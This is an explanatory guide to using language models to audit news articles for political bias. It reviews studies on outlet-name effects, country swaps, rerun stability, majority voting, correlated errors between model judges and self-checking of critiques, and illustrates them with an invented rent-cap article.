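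The published version appeared in *Science Advances* on 7 November 2025. Its abstract, reproduced in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, has the same counts and the same finding about Chinese authors as the preprint's, but describes the effect more narrowly, as a bias in the models' "own judgment of agreement with narrative statements". The university's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a drop of up to 75% for DeepSeek on topics like Taiwan. That figure is hard to reconcile with the preprint's average of 24 points, and may come from the preprint's ambiguous phrase that scores "dropped to almost 25%".

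### The same story from different outlets

Experiments with news outlets support the same conclusion. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, which they would not have done if they had judged only the content. The larger models had stronger preferences than the smallest. Preferences were more uneven for news outlets than for academic journals or online shops.

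Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect, so an auditor should delete the outlet's name instead. The auditor should also delete web addresses and social media handles, because many of the models ranked outlets in much the same order whichever form of the name they were given.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the swap test, though with AI agents that choose between items. The researchers swapped the displayed sources of two items and balanced the order in which the items appeared. Agents chose the same item more often when it was shown with the source they preferred.

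A preference for particular outlets can look like a political preference. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models consistently tended to cite left-leaning news sources. When Khan and colleagues accounted for outlet preferences in a similar setting, their conclusions about the models' politics changed substantially. A model might choose a New York Times story because it rates the paper as reliable, not because it favors the story's slant. Similarly, if an audit names the outlet, the model's critique could reflect either its rating of the outlet's reliability or a political preference.

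Choosing a story is still a different task from judging its lean. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) tested how models judge lean by having GPT-4o and two smaller models label news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, with and without the source. Naming the source sometimes shifted the label towards the source's own politics. This could help when an article was typical of its outlet, but it misled the models when the article's politics differed from the outlet's.

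### What models think of outlets

A name can influence a verdict only if the model associates something with it. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) gave three models the names of 47 outlets, 27 American and 20 German, and asked them to rate each outlet's political bias and credibility without seeing any articles. They compared the answers with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with public surveys. The table gives rank correlations for the American outlets, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

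| Compared with | Bias ratings | Credibility ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

Republicans and Democrats roughly agree with the models about which outlets lean which way. The two groups differ much more over which outlets to trust, and the models' ratings are closer to the Democrats'. The experts' credibility ratings are too, correlating at 0.72 with the Democrats' and −0.47 with the Republicans'. Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models may appear partisan because they follow expert opinion. If so, the fairness of the models' ratings depends on whether the experts are right, which the correlations don't show.

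The models may also be repeating published ratings from memory. Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides appeared in 1.8% of GPT-OSS 120B's explanations and a handful of times in Llama 3.3's. Neither appeared in Mixtral's, but its ratings matched the experts' about as well. Mixtral could have learned the published ratings without naming their sources, so the high correlations are weak evidence that any of the models can assess an outlet independently.

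The results were worse for Bangladesh, which gets less attention from English-language raters. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models about the 20 most popular outlets there and compared their answers with those of 32 people who had a background in journalism or media studies. The models' credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another but at only 0.45 with the human ratings. Models can therefore agree with one another and still be inaccurate, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text.

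Most of the models also gave higher credibility ratings to outlets they associated with the Awami League than to those they associated with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, about 1.5 times as high on average. By majority vote, the human panel called 19 of the 20 outlets independent. Gemini 1.5 Flash came closest to the panel by calling every outlet independent, a label it could have given without knowing anything about them. The panel was small and mostly under 30, so it is an imperfect standard, but the models' party labels are so doubtful that they should not influence an audit.

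### Asking a model to argue both sides

Developers use a related test on the models themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes pairs of requests that take opposite political positions on the same topic, such as requests for one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican healthcare policy. The company ran 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

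Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The test conditions differed, because Claude had its usual standing instructions, which ask for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Because a Claude model was grading Claude models, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But if each grader passed 90% of pairs, close to the average of the six scores, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

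They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic checked by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably better argued. Claude gave both kinds of pair failing grades. An auditor comparing two critiques has to decide whether to pass similar pairs, since a model could return two courteous critiques of equal length but find serious faults in only one version of the article.

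Unlike a swap, this test uses two requests that call for different arguments. One side may have better evidence on a given topic, so the answers should not always be equal. A model could also argue both sides well and still judge articles unevenly.

### Swapping countries

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios, with help from researchers in international law, in which one country's forces commit an act such as a war crime against another. They then swapped the aggressor and victim countries and kept the other facts the same. They used generic place names and set the events in the future so that nothing in the models' training data could contradict them. Seven open-weight models analysed the scenarios in tasks such as classifying the act legally or defending one side.

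Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 in each of five categories, for a total of up to 15: wording, severity, depth of argument, use of legal standards and assignment of blame. For a sample of scenarios, the researchers then kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening line of the prompt, as step 6 of a swap test requires.

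| Change | Countries in conflict or tension | Fictional or uncontested countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line reworded | 2.54 | 2.25 |
| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Added by the swap | 1.24 | 0.57 |

About two-thirds of the difference between answers about rival countries appeared even without swapping the names, so judging by the 3.78 alone would greatly overestimate the bias. Swapping the names still increased the difference, and did so more for rivals such as Russia and Ukraine than for the control countries. All seven models treated the rivals less evenly than the controls.

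Some of the remaining difference may have come from implausible scenarios. In 22% of the pairs involving rivals, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country but accepted it for the other. Telling it to accept the stated facts reduced its score by about a point. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that real names carry historical associations and that fictional countries cannot fully separate those associations from political bias, a weakness shared by party swaps in news stories.

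The judge might have been biased too, so the researchers had it score 1,050 pairs again with the names hidden. They replaced the countries with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removed capitals, leaders and other identifying details. Hiding the names lowered total scores by only 0.25 points for rival countries and 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the countries added about 0.2 points on the 15-point scale.

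The judge was less consistent about which country an answer favoured. With names visible, it rated 78% of the uneven pairs involving Israel as favouring Israel, compared with 50% with names hidden. For the United States, the share fell from 79% to 54%, but for Ukraine only from 82% to 72%. Either the names had biased the judge or hiding them had removed knowledge it needed to interpret the answers, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. It shows that a judge can be reliable about how much two texts differ but much less reliable about which side the difference favours, which is usually what people want to know about news.

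### Whether to hide the outlet

The case for naming the outlet is that its record is evidence of how reliable a report is. Suppose two newspapers publish identical reports based on anonymous officials. If 90% of one paper's anonymously sourced scoops have held up and only half of the other's have, a sensible reader will believe the first paper's report more readily. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has models assess whole outlets by professional fact-checkers' criteria, without analysing individual articles. A pattern of one-sided story selection is visible only across an outlet's coverage.

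An outlet's record helps a model judge whether a claim is true or whether an omission is likely to be part of a habit, but it has no bearing on whether "regime" is a loaded word for an elected government or whether the writer quoted both sides. If a model changes its answer to either of the last two questions when it learns the outlet's name, it is applying two standards to the same text.

An audit is most useful when an article doesn't match its outlet's reputation, and naming the outlet also does the most harm in those cases. When a partisan site publishes a fair article or a respected paper publishes a slanted one, the name suggests the wrong verdict. If the auditor then averages the verdicts to rate the outlet, the rating will partly repeat the reputation the model already associated with it.

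GPT-4o was more accurate when given outlet information in the study by Wang and colleagues. Such gains in published tests are a poor argument for naming the outlet when the reference labels mostly follow the outlet.

It makes sense to audit the text blind, record the verdict and flags, and only then name the outlet. The auditor can then ask which claims depend on trusting the publisher and what evidence there is about its record. Each point about that record needs a source the auditor can check, because the model's memory is not enough, especially for a small or foreign outlet. The University of Zurich similarly advises running an evaluation with and without the source named. If the flags about wording change between the two runs, the auditor should keep those from the blind run.

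Removing the name does not guarantee that the audit is blind. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the country names, their second judge, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in about 45% of the pairs from active conflicts. Removing the other clues cut that to 10%. An auditor can run the same check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess which outlet published each article. If it is often right, the text needs more editing, starting with the details it cites for its guesses.

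## Repeating the audit and asking other models

Hiding the outlet's name does not guarantee that a second audit of the same article will return the same verdict. An auditor can check by repeating the audit in three ways:

1. Run the same prompt on the same article at least five times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Reword the prompt without changing the standard it sets, and run the new version as many times.
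3. Give the original prompt to a model from another company, again several times.

If the same model gives a different verdict on the same article and prompt, the cause is chance, and the article probably lies near the boundary between two verdicts for that model. If rewording the prompt changes the verdict, the verdict depends on how the auditor phrased the question. If switching models changes it, it depends on what each model counts as left, right or fair.

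The plain reruns come first because, as in a swap test, the auditor needs to know how much the verdicts vary on their own.

Two or three runs are too few to show that a verdict is stable. If a model calls an article "centre" in 70% of runs and "leans left" in the rest, three runs will all agree 37% of the time, and five runs will all agree 17% of the time.

### How many runs are enough

The Media Bias Detector's own check ran each article five times, and the lean score changed at least once for 30% of articles. The most detailed estimate of how many runs an auditor needs comes from a study outside news, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). The study had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions in areas such as coding, writing and ethics. Each model judged each pair 50 times. The answers in each pair were deliberately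 close in quality, which makes this a hard test of stability.

On average, 13.6% of runs went against the model's most common choice. For 28% of the questions the figure was above 20%, and for one it reached 56%, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs to see how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

| Number of runs | Chance of matching the 50-run verdict |
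|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

Reaching 95% took 11 runs because a few questions accounted for most of the instability. If every question had been equally unstable, three runs would have been enough. On average, 2.9% of runs went against the majority on the 14 most stable questions, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. For the less stable group, a majority vote needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

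A fixed number of runs wastes effort on clear articles and is too small for borderline ones. An auditor can start with five runs and go on to 11 or more only if those five disagree. The report should then give the split, because an editor learns more from "seven of 11 runs returned 'leans left'" than from the winning label alone.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, also makes verdicts more stable. At a temperature of zero, the share of runs that differed from the majority verdict fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. But this can hide how close a verdict was, since the model may give the same answer every time for an article that would get mixed verdicts at a higher temperature.

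Yagubyan's figures may not apply to news. He varied the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance. The 50-run verdict is only the model's usual answer, which may be wrong.

### Changing the wording or the scale

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt that asked for the same judgement in different words. On a subset of ten questions, the new wording changed the majority choice in five of 20 cases. Some of those cases were probably close enough to go either way.

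Changing the rating scale can matter as much as changing the wording. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news articles. They used 16 scales, such as −1 to +1, 1 to 5 and 0 to 20, with and without decimals. They converted every score to a common range and divided that range into thirds for left, centre and right.

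Changing one feature of the scale moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into a different third. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. Adding a detailed scoring guide did not help, but more reasoning effort reduced the problem slightly in the three models where the team tested it. An auditor who reports that 20% of a newspaper's articles lean left should check that a second scale gives a similar figure.

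A model can also give the same wrong verdict however the prompt is worded. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested 20 prompts on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The model tended to reach the same wrong answer whether the prompt was formal, conversational or differently organized, a pattern the paper calls "Stubborn Consistency". The paper suggests that the model was relying on what it remembered, so the phrasing made little difference. A model with a fixed but mistaken idea of a politician or party could repeat the same error just as consistently when it audits an article.

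### Repeatable and still biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same problem in models that compare two answers. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models and measured test–retest reliability, or how closely repeated runs agree, for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

Yet both models favoured answers in one position. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an even-handed judge would choose each position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 percentage points, so one position won about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points. The fault is avoidable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4.

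Neither Norman and colleagues nor Yagubyan studied news. An audit of a single article has no first and second answer, but when an auditor asks a model which of two reports is more slanted, the order of the reports may affect its choice. The auditor can run the comparison in both orders and discard the result if the choice depends on the order.

### What a majority vote can fix

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency sampling, which takes the majority answer from several runs, for reasoning problems such as arithmetic. The reasoning differs from run to run, and only the final answers count in the vote. This works well when runs with sound reasoning reach the same answer and runs with mistakes reach many different ones.

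Mistakes in an audit have fewer places to scatter. There may be only two possible verdicts, "slanted" and "not slanted", and a model may keep making the same mistake. Suppose that it wrongly calls a neutral article slanted in 80% of runs. The majority of 11 runs is wrong whenever six or more of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

which comes to 98.8%. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

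| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

Taking a majority vote across runs removes occasional slips, but it makes an error that occurs in most runs more likely. In an audit of a whole newspaper, voting can therefore increase directional error. If a model has a 60% chance of calling each of 100 fair articles "left", single runs will produce about 60 false verdicts, and majority votes of 11 runs will produce about 75. Averaging numerical scores avoids that increase but doesn't reduce the original directional error.

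The voted verdict also looks more trustworthy than it is, because repeating the whole vote will almost always give the same result. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how misleading such agreement can be, using data from 53 participants in a graduate computing course. The participants put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On the multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

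GPT-4.1 is an old model, and stronger ones would get more of these questions right. For every model and test, answers that the model gave more consistently were more often correct, but the link was too weak to use consistency as a measure of how likely an answer is to be right.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If one model repeats the same mistakes, an auditor might ask several models and take a vote. The case for this goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and that their mistakes are independent.

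In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the second assumption on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people.

The models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation:

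effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. With the same correlation, three judges would count as 1.7 votes, and any number of judges would count as no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, still far below the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

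*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all pairs of models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so using better models does not solve this problem.

There are signs of the same problem in news. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment with different definitions of bias, the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Part of that gap arose because people often disagreed with one another, which made their ratings harder for any model to match. But all four models also gave lower bias ratings than people did, averaging 2.09 to 2.45 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.11 for people. Averaging the four models' ratings would not have removed that difference.

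### Judges chosen for their politics

Models with different political leanings can still give similar scores, so combining them may not cancel out their biases. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) used a panel of three models to score how models behaved in 20 political role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras. From their own early results, they chose Grok 4.1 as the most right-leaning judge, GPT-4.1 mini as the most left-leaning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as relatively centrist. The judges agreed closely. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.84 to 0.91.

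The researchers also gave the judges three control texts whose politics they knew. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the clearly left-leaning text averaged +50.1 and the clearly right-leaning one −62.3. The balanced text averaged +15.5, left of zero, and its scores varied very little.

The scoring formula may explain much of that. Each judge scores a text from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The formula subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by the trait's weight and adds up the ten products. "Nuanced pragmatism", or weighing competing values, counts as left-leaning with a weight of +0.875, while "moral certainty" counts as right-leaning with a weight of −1.

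Suppose a judge gives a balanced text 18 for nuance, 6 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. Nuance contributes 8 × 0.875 = 7 points and certainty contributes −4 × −1 = 4, so the text scores +11, which places it to the left only because it covers both sides.

The +15.5 is therefore poor evidence that the judges lean left, but it does show that judges with different leanings can agree on an off-centre score. The same could happen in a news audit, where every model on a panel usually gets the same prompt and scale. A definition that favours one side will then push all their verdicts in the same direction.

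### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. The company's Grok model writes the articles. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, researchers at Ghent University had four models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. The five-point scale ran from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor".

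| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

The four judges differed widely in how much bias they found. Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, although their ratings were usually within one step of each other. An estimate of the share of Wikipedia's political biographies that are biased would therefore depend heavily on which model was the judge.

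All four judges did agree that Grokipedia was the less neutral of the two encyclopedias, though Grok found the smallest gap. This result is more reliable than the percentages because a strict judge is strict with both encyclopedias, so differences in strictness largely cancel out.

The team also removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt, in case its resemblance to Wikipedia's own policy had favoured Wikipedia. On a sample of 100 article pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This agreement is weaker evidence of consistency for a model like DeepSeek, which uses "neutral" so often that two unrelated sets of its ratings would match about three-quarters of the time. The check also cannot rule out a preference that all four models share. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, which may make the models more likely to rate its style as neutral. The researchers had no human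 ratings to test this against.

### The Guardian and the BBC

*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) found that models disagreed about which way the news leaned. The study used about 22,000 articles that the two British outlets published between 2020 and 2024 on Russia and Ukraine or on Israel and the Palestinians. Three models labelled each article left, centre or right: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT (an older kind of language model) trained to classify political bias. The table gives the average scores, where −1 means every article was labelled left and +1 means every article was labelled right.

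| Coverage | BERT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, Israel–Hamas | +0.35 | −0.31 | −0.08 |
| BBC, Russia–Ukraine | +0.21 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Guardian, Israel–Hamas | +0.12 | −0.57 | −0.28 |
| Guardian, Russia–Ukraine | +0.03 | −0.39 | −0.11 |

BERT classified the BBC's coverage of Israel and Hamas as leaning right, DeepSeek classified it as leaning left, and Gemini rated it close to neutral. The team processed each article several times and kept the most common label, which made each model's answer steadier, but the three models still disagreed.

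As with the encyclopedias, the models' results matched better on a comparison. All three placed the Guardian to the left of the BBC on both conflicts. On Israel and Hamas, their estimates of the distance were also similar, ranging from 0.20 to 0.26.

Comparisons over time were less reliable. BERT's shares of left and right labels imply that the BBC's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians moved 0.14 points to the right after the war began in October 2023, while DeepSeek's imply that it moved 0.16 points to the left. Chandra and colleagues conclude that coverage shifted towards the left after the two wars broke out, but BERT's average scores moved to the right both times.

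The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which model was closest to the truth. Part of the trouble may be that the researchers deliberately did not define "left" and "right" for DeepSeek and Gemini. It isn't obvious which label fits a factual report about an air strike, and each model had to choose one without a definition.

### What agreement between models is worth

Agreement between models is good evidence that a result does not depend on one model's quirks. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, researchers repeated their analysis of 10,000 television news episodes with five models, and the main results held, including the finding that Fox News was more conservative than MSNBC was liberal. The researchers call this strong evidence that their conclusions do not depend on their choice of model.

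That is fair, but it doesn't show that the models' centre is neutral. The finding about Fox and MSNBC compares how far each is from zero, the centre of the scale. If all five models placed zero slightly too far left, Fox would look more extreme than it is and MSNBC less extreme, and the models' ratings would still agree. A claim that Fox is to the right of MSNBC would not depend on where the models placed zero.

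Different models can share such an error, partly because their developers train them on much of the same web text and then tune them in similar ways, often towards caution. Centre collapse is common among commercial models, so a unanimous "centre" rating from several of them would be weak evidence that an article is balanced. Adding more models may not correct a directional error either, since nearly all the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested erred in the same direction.

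If three models share a habit that would have produced the same verdict anyway, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. An auditor can check for such habits by giving the models some articles that readers from both parties have already judged fair. If the models call most of those articles "left", their agreement on the next article is weak evidence of its bias. Disagreement between the models is useful even without this test, because it shows which articles a person should read.

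## Applying the critique's standards to the critique

A model can return the same verdict on every run and still explain it in a slanted way. When it writes a critique, it chooses which sentences to flag, picks words for its objections and leaves things out. Reporters make the same choices, so a critique can commit any of the faults it names. The self-application test checks for this, and an auditor can run it in four parts:

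1. Audit the critique as an unsigned text.
2. Apply the same standards to an article about the same event that leans the other way, and compare the flags.
3. Check that the flags support the verdict.
4. Rewrite the article as the critique advises, and audit the new version.

No published study appears to have run these tests on news critiques at scale. Researchers have tried some of the steps separately, mostly on rewritten news, articles written by models, or mathematics problems.

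### An invented example

Suppose a local news site publishes this passage:

> (1) The Carrow city council rammed through a rent cap on Tuesday night, voting 5–4 after an hour of debate. (2) The cap limits annual increases to 3%. (3) "This will kill construction in this town," said Dana Pruitt, who owns 40 flats. (4) Economists say that rent caps reduce the supply of housing. (5) Supporters say that the cap will protect tenants. (6) The mayor plans to sign it this week.

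An auditor asks a model to score the lean from −5 (favours the cap's supporters) to +5 (favours its opponents) and to flag any faults. The model replies:

> Lean: +3.
> Flag 1: "Rammed through" is loaded language.
> Flag 2: The writer quotes a landlord but no tenant.
> Flag 3: "Economists say" is vague attribution, because the writer names nobody.
> Flag 4: The writer leaves out Carrow's soaring rents, which housing experts have long called a crisis.
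> Overall, this hit piece gives readers only the landlords' side.

### Auditing the critique as an unsigned text

For the first test, the auditor opens a new conversation and pastes in the article and the critique. The prompt calls the critique "a review of this article" and gives no author. The model then looks for the same four faults in the review:

| Standard | Fault in the article | Possible fault in the critique |
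|---|---|---|
| Avoid loaded language | "rammed through" | "hit piece", "soaring" |
| Give both sides a voice | Quotes a landlord but no tenant | Objects to the article but offers no defence of it |
| Say who makes each claim | "Economists say" | "housing experts" |
| Include facts that matter | Leaves out local rents | Leaves out sentence 5, which gives the supporters' view |

The last row is the most serious because sentence 5 disproves the critique's closing claim that the article gives "only the landlords' side". The article also gives the supporters' side, though briefly.

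The model can only notice that if it has the article. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 3,563 peer reviews of scientific papers without showing it the papers. They conclude that such grades can measure whether a review looks analytical, but not whether its criticisms are correct. Reviews from an AI system averaged 3.50 out of 5 for reasoning, compared with 2.86 for human reviews, but length and venue explained 74% of the gap. The model's scores on nine criteria also tended to rise and fall together, as if it were mostly recording one general impression. The researchers recommend tying each judgement to a specific passage, which is safer than asking for a list of scores.

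The new conversation matters because a model tends to stick with an answer it can see. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them a second chance to answer. Gemma 3 12B, their main model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. It never changed its answer when it could see its first one and received no advice.

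The models also overreacted to disagreement. When told that another model had chosen the other latitude, they lowered their confidence more than that model's stated accuracy justified. Asking "are you sure?" in the original conversation is therefore a poor test of a critique, because whether the model stands by it may depend on whether someone objects rather than on whether the critique is good.

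Presenting the critique as someone else's text can help. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning on mathematics and logic problems. They measured how often the model explicitly rejected the step when it appeared only as the model's own thought, and how often when they also presented it as outside text, such as a user message. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it 53% of the time as its own thought and 93% when a user message repeated it. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective way of labelling the step as outside text raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two showed no clear effect.

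Those percentages come from only 30 problems per combination. The wrong steps also had one right answer, which a question about fair wording may not have. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. Still, this test is meant to get a model to name faults, and changing the label made the models better at that.

The auditor should not replace the missing signature with another one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. The average was about 4.9 when the prompt called a set "your own selection" and 4.5 when it credited "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that three leading models scored the same document differently after he renamed the file, so a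 neutral name such as "review.txt" is the safest choice.

### Judging the opposite article

For the second test, the auditor finds a report of the same event that leans the other way:

> (1) Carrow tenants won long-overdue relief on Tuesday night when the city council voted 5–4 to cap rents. (2) The cap limits annual increases to 3%. (3) "I can finally stop packing every spring," said Maria Bello, who rents a flat on Mill Street. (4) Researchers say that rent caps keep families in their homes. (5) Opponents say that the cap will discourage building. (6) The mayor plans to sign it this week.

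This passage has problems close to the first three the model flagged. "Long-overdue relief" is as loaded as "rammed through", the writer quotes a tenant but no landlord, and "researchers" is as vague as "economists". If the model flags only "long-overdue", it has applied its other two standards to only one side.

With full-length articles, the auditor can also compare flags per 1,000 words, which adjusts for differences in length. Suppose the first article has 600 words and 9 flags, and the second has 800 words and 4 flags. The rates are 9 ÷ 600 × 1,000 = 15 and 4 ÷ 800 × 1,000 = 5 flags per 1,000 words.

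The threefold difference is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only 13 flags. The first article contains 43% of the words, so if the two articles were equally faulty, an even-handed model would put about 43% of the flags there on average. It would put nine or more of the 13 there about 5% of the time by chance. A reliable comparison needs several pairs of articles.

One article may also be more slanted than the other. If one outlet is more partisan than its rival, as Fox News was in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, an even-handed critic would flag it more often. The flag rates are therefore useful mainly as a warning, and matched passages are better evidence of a double standard. For each flag in one article, the auditor looks for an equivalent phrase in the other and checks whether the model flagged it too.

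Two real articles never match as closely as the two versions in a swap test, but they contain the kinds of slant that writers on each side actually use.

### Checking that the flags support the verdict

A sound verdict can rest on weak flags, and sound flags can accompany a verdict they do not justify. The auditor can check in four steps:

1. Find every quotation in the article.
2. Note which side each flagged passage favours, if either.
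3. Cross out flags that misquote the article, treat a speaker's words as the writer's or depend on facts nobody has checked.
4. Ask a person, or a model in a new conversation, to score the lean from the remaining flags and the sentences they refer to.

In the Carrow critique, the flagged phrase "rammed through" favours the cap's opponents because it makes the council's majority look bad. Quoting only a landlord also favours them. Vague attribution doesn't inherently favour either side, but here it supports a claim that helps the opponents. The flag about soaring rents is left out until someone looks up Carrow's rents.

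The three remaining flags all point towards the opponents, which supports a positive score. They do not show that the score should be +3 rather than +2, and no formula converts flags into points. They also do not support the phrase "hit piece", which implies that the writer set out to do damage. The editor can keep the direction of the verdict and ignore that phrase.

If a model begins by calling an article biased, that answer may also affect which sentences it flags next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's yes-or-no answer to one question shifts its answer to a second, different question, in a direction that depends on the model.

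Some evidence suggests that models can tell a serious objection from padding. In a small trial, Chen, Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two reviews of each of 35 papers, matched for length and detail. One centred on a specific fault the model had identified, and the other on minor requests. The model scored the review centred on a fault higher for 33 of the 35 papers. However, it had written both reviews itself, and nobody had confirmed that the faults were real.

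### Rewriting the article and auditing it again

If a critique is coherent, an article that follows its advice should pass the next audit. Suppose a model rewrites the first Carrow article like this, taking the tenant's words from the rival report:

> (1) The Carrow city council approved a rent cap on Tuesday night, voting 5–4 after an hour of debate. (2) The cap limits annual increases to 3%. (3) "This will kill construction in this town," said Dana Pruitt, who owns 40 flats. (4) "I can finally stop packing every spring," said Maria Bello, who rents a flat on Mill Street. (5) Supporters say that the cap will protect tenants. (6) The mayor plans to sign it this week.

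The auditor runs the original prompt on this version in a new conversation. The result could mean several things:

| Second audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No lean and no faults | The advice was coherent by the model's own standard |
| Same lean, new flags | The first critique missed faults, or the model finds faults in almost anything |
| Same lean, same flags, although the words are gone | The model is reacting to the subject, not the text |
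| Opposite lean | The advice went too far, or the rewrite lost something important |

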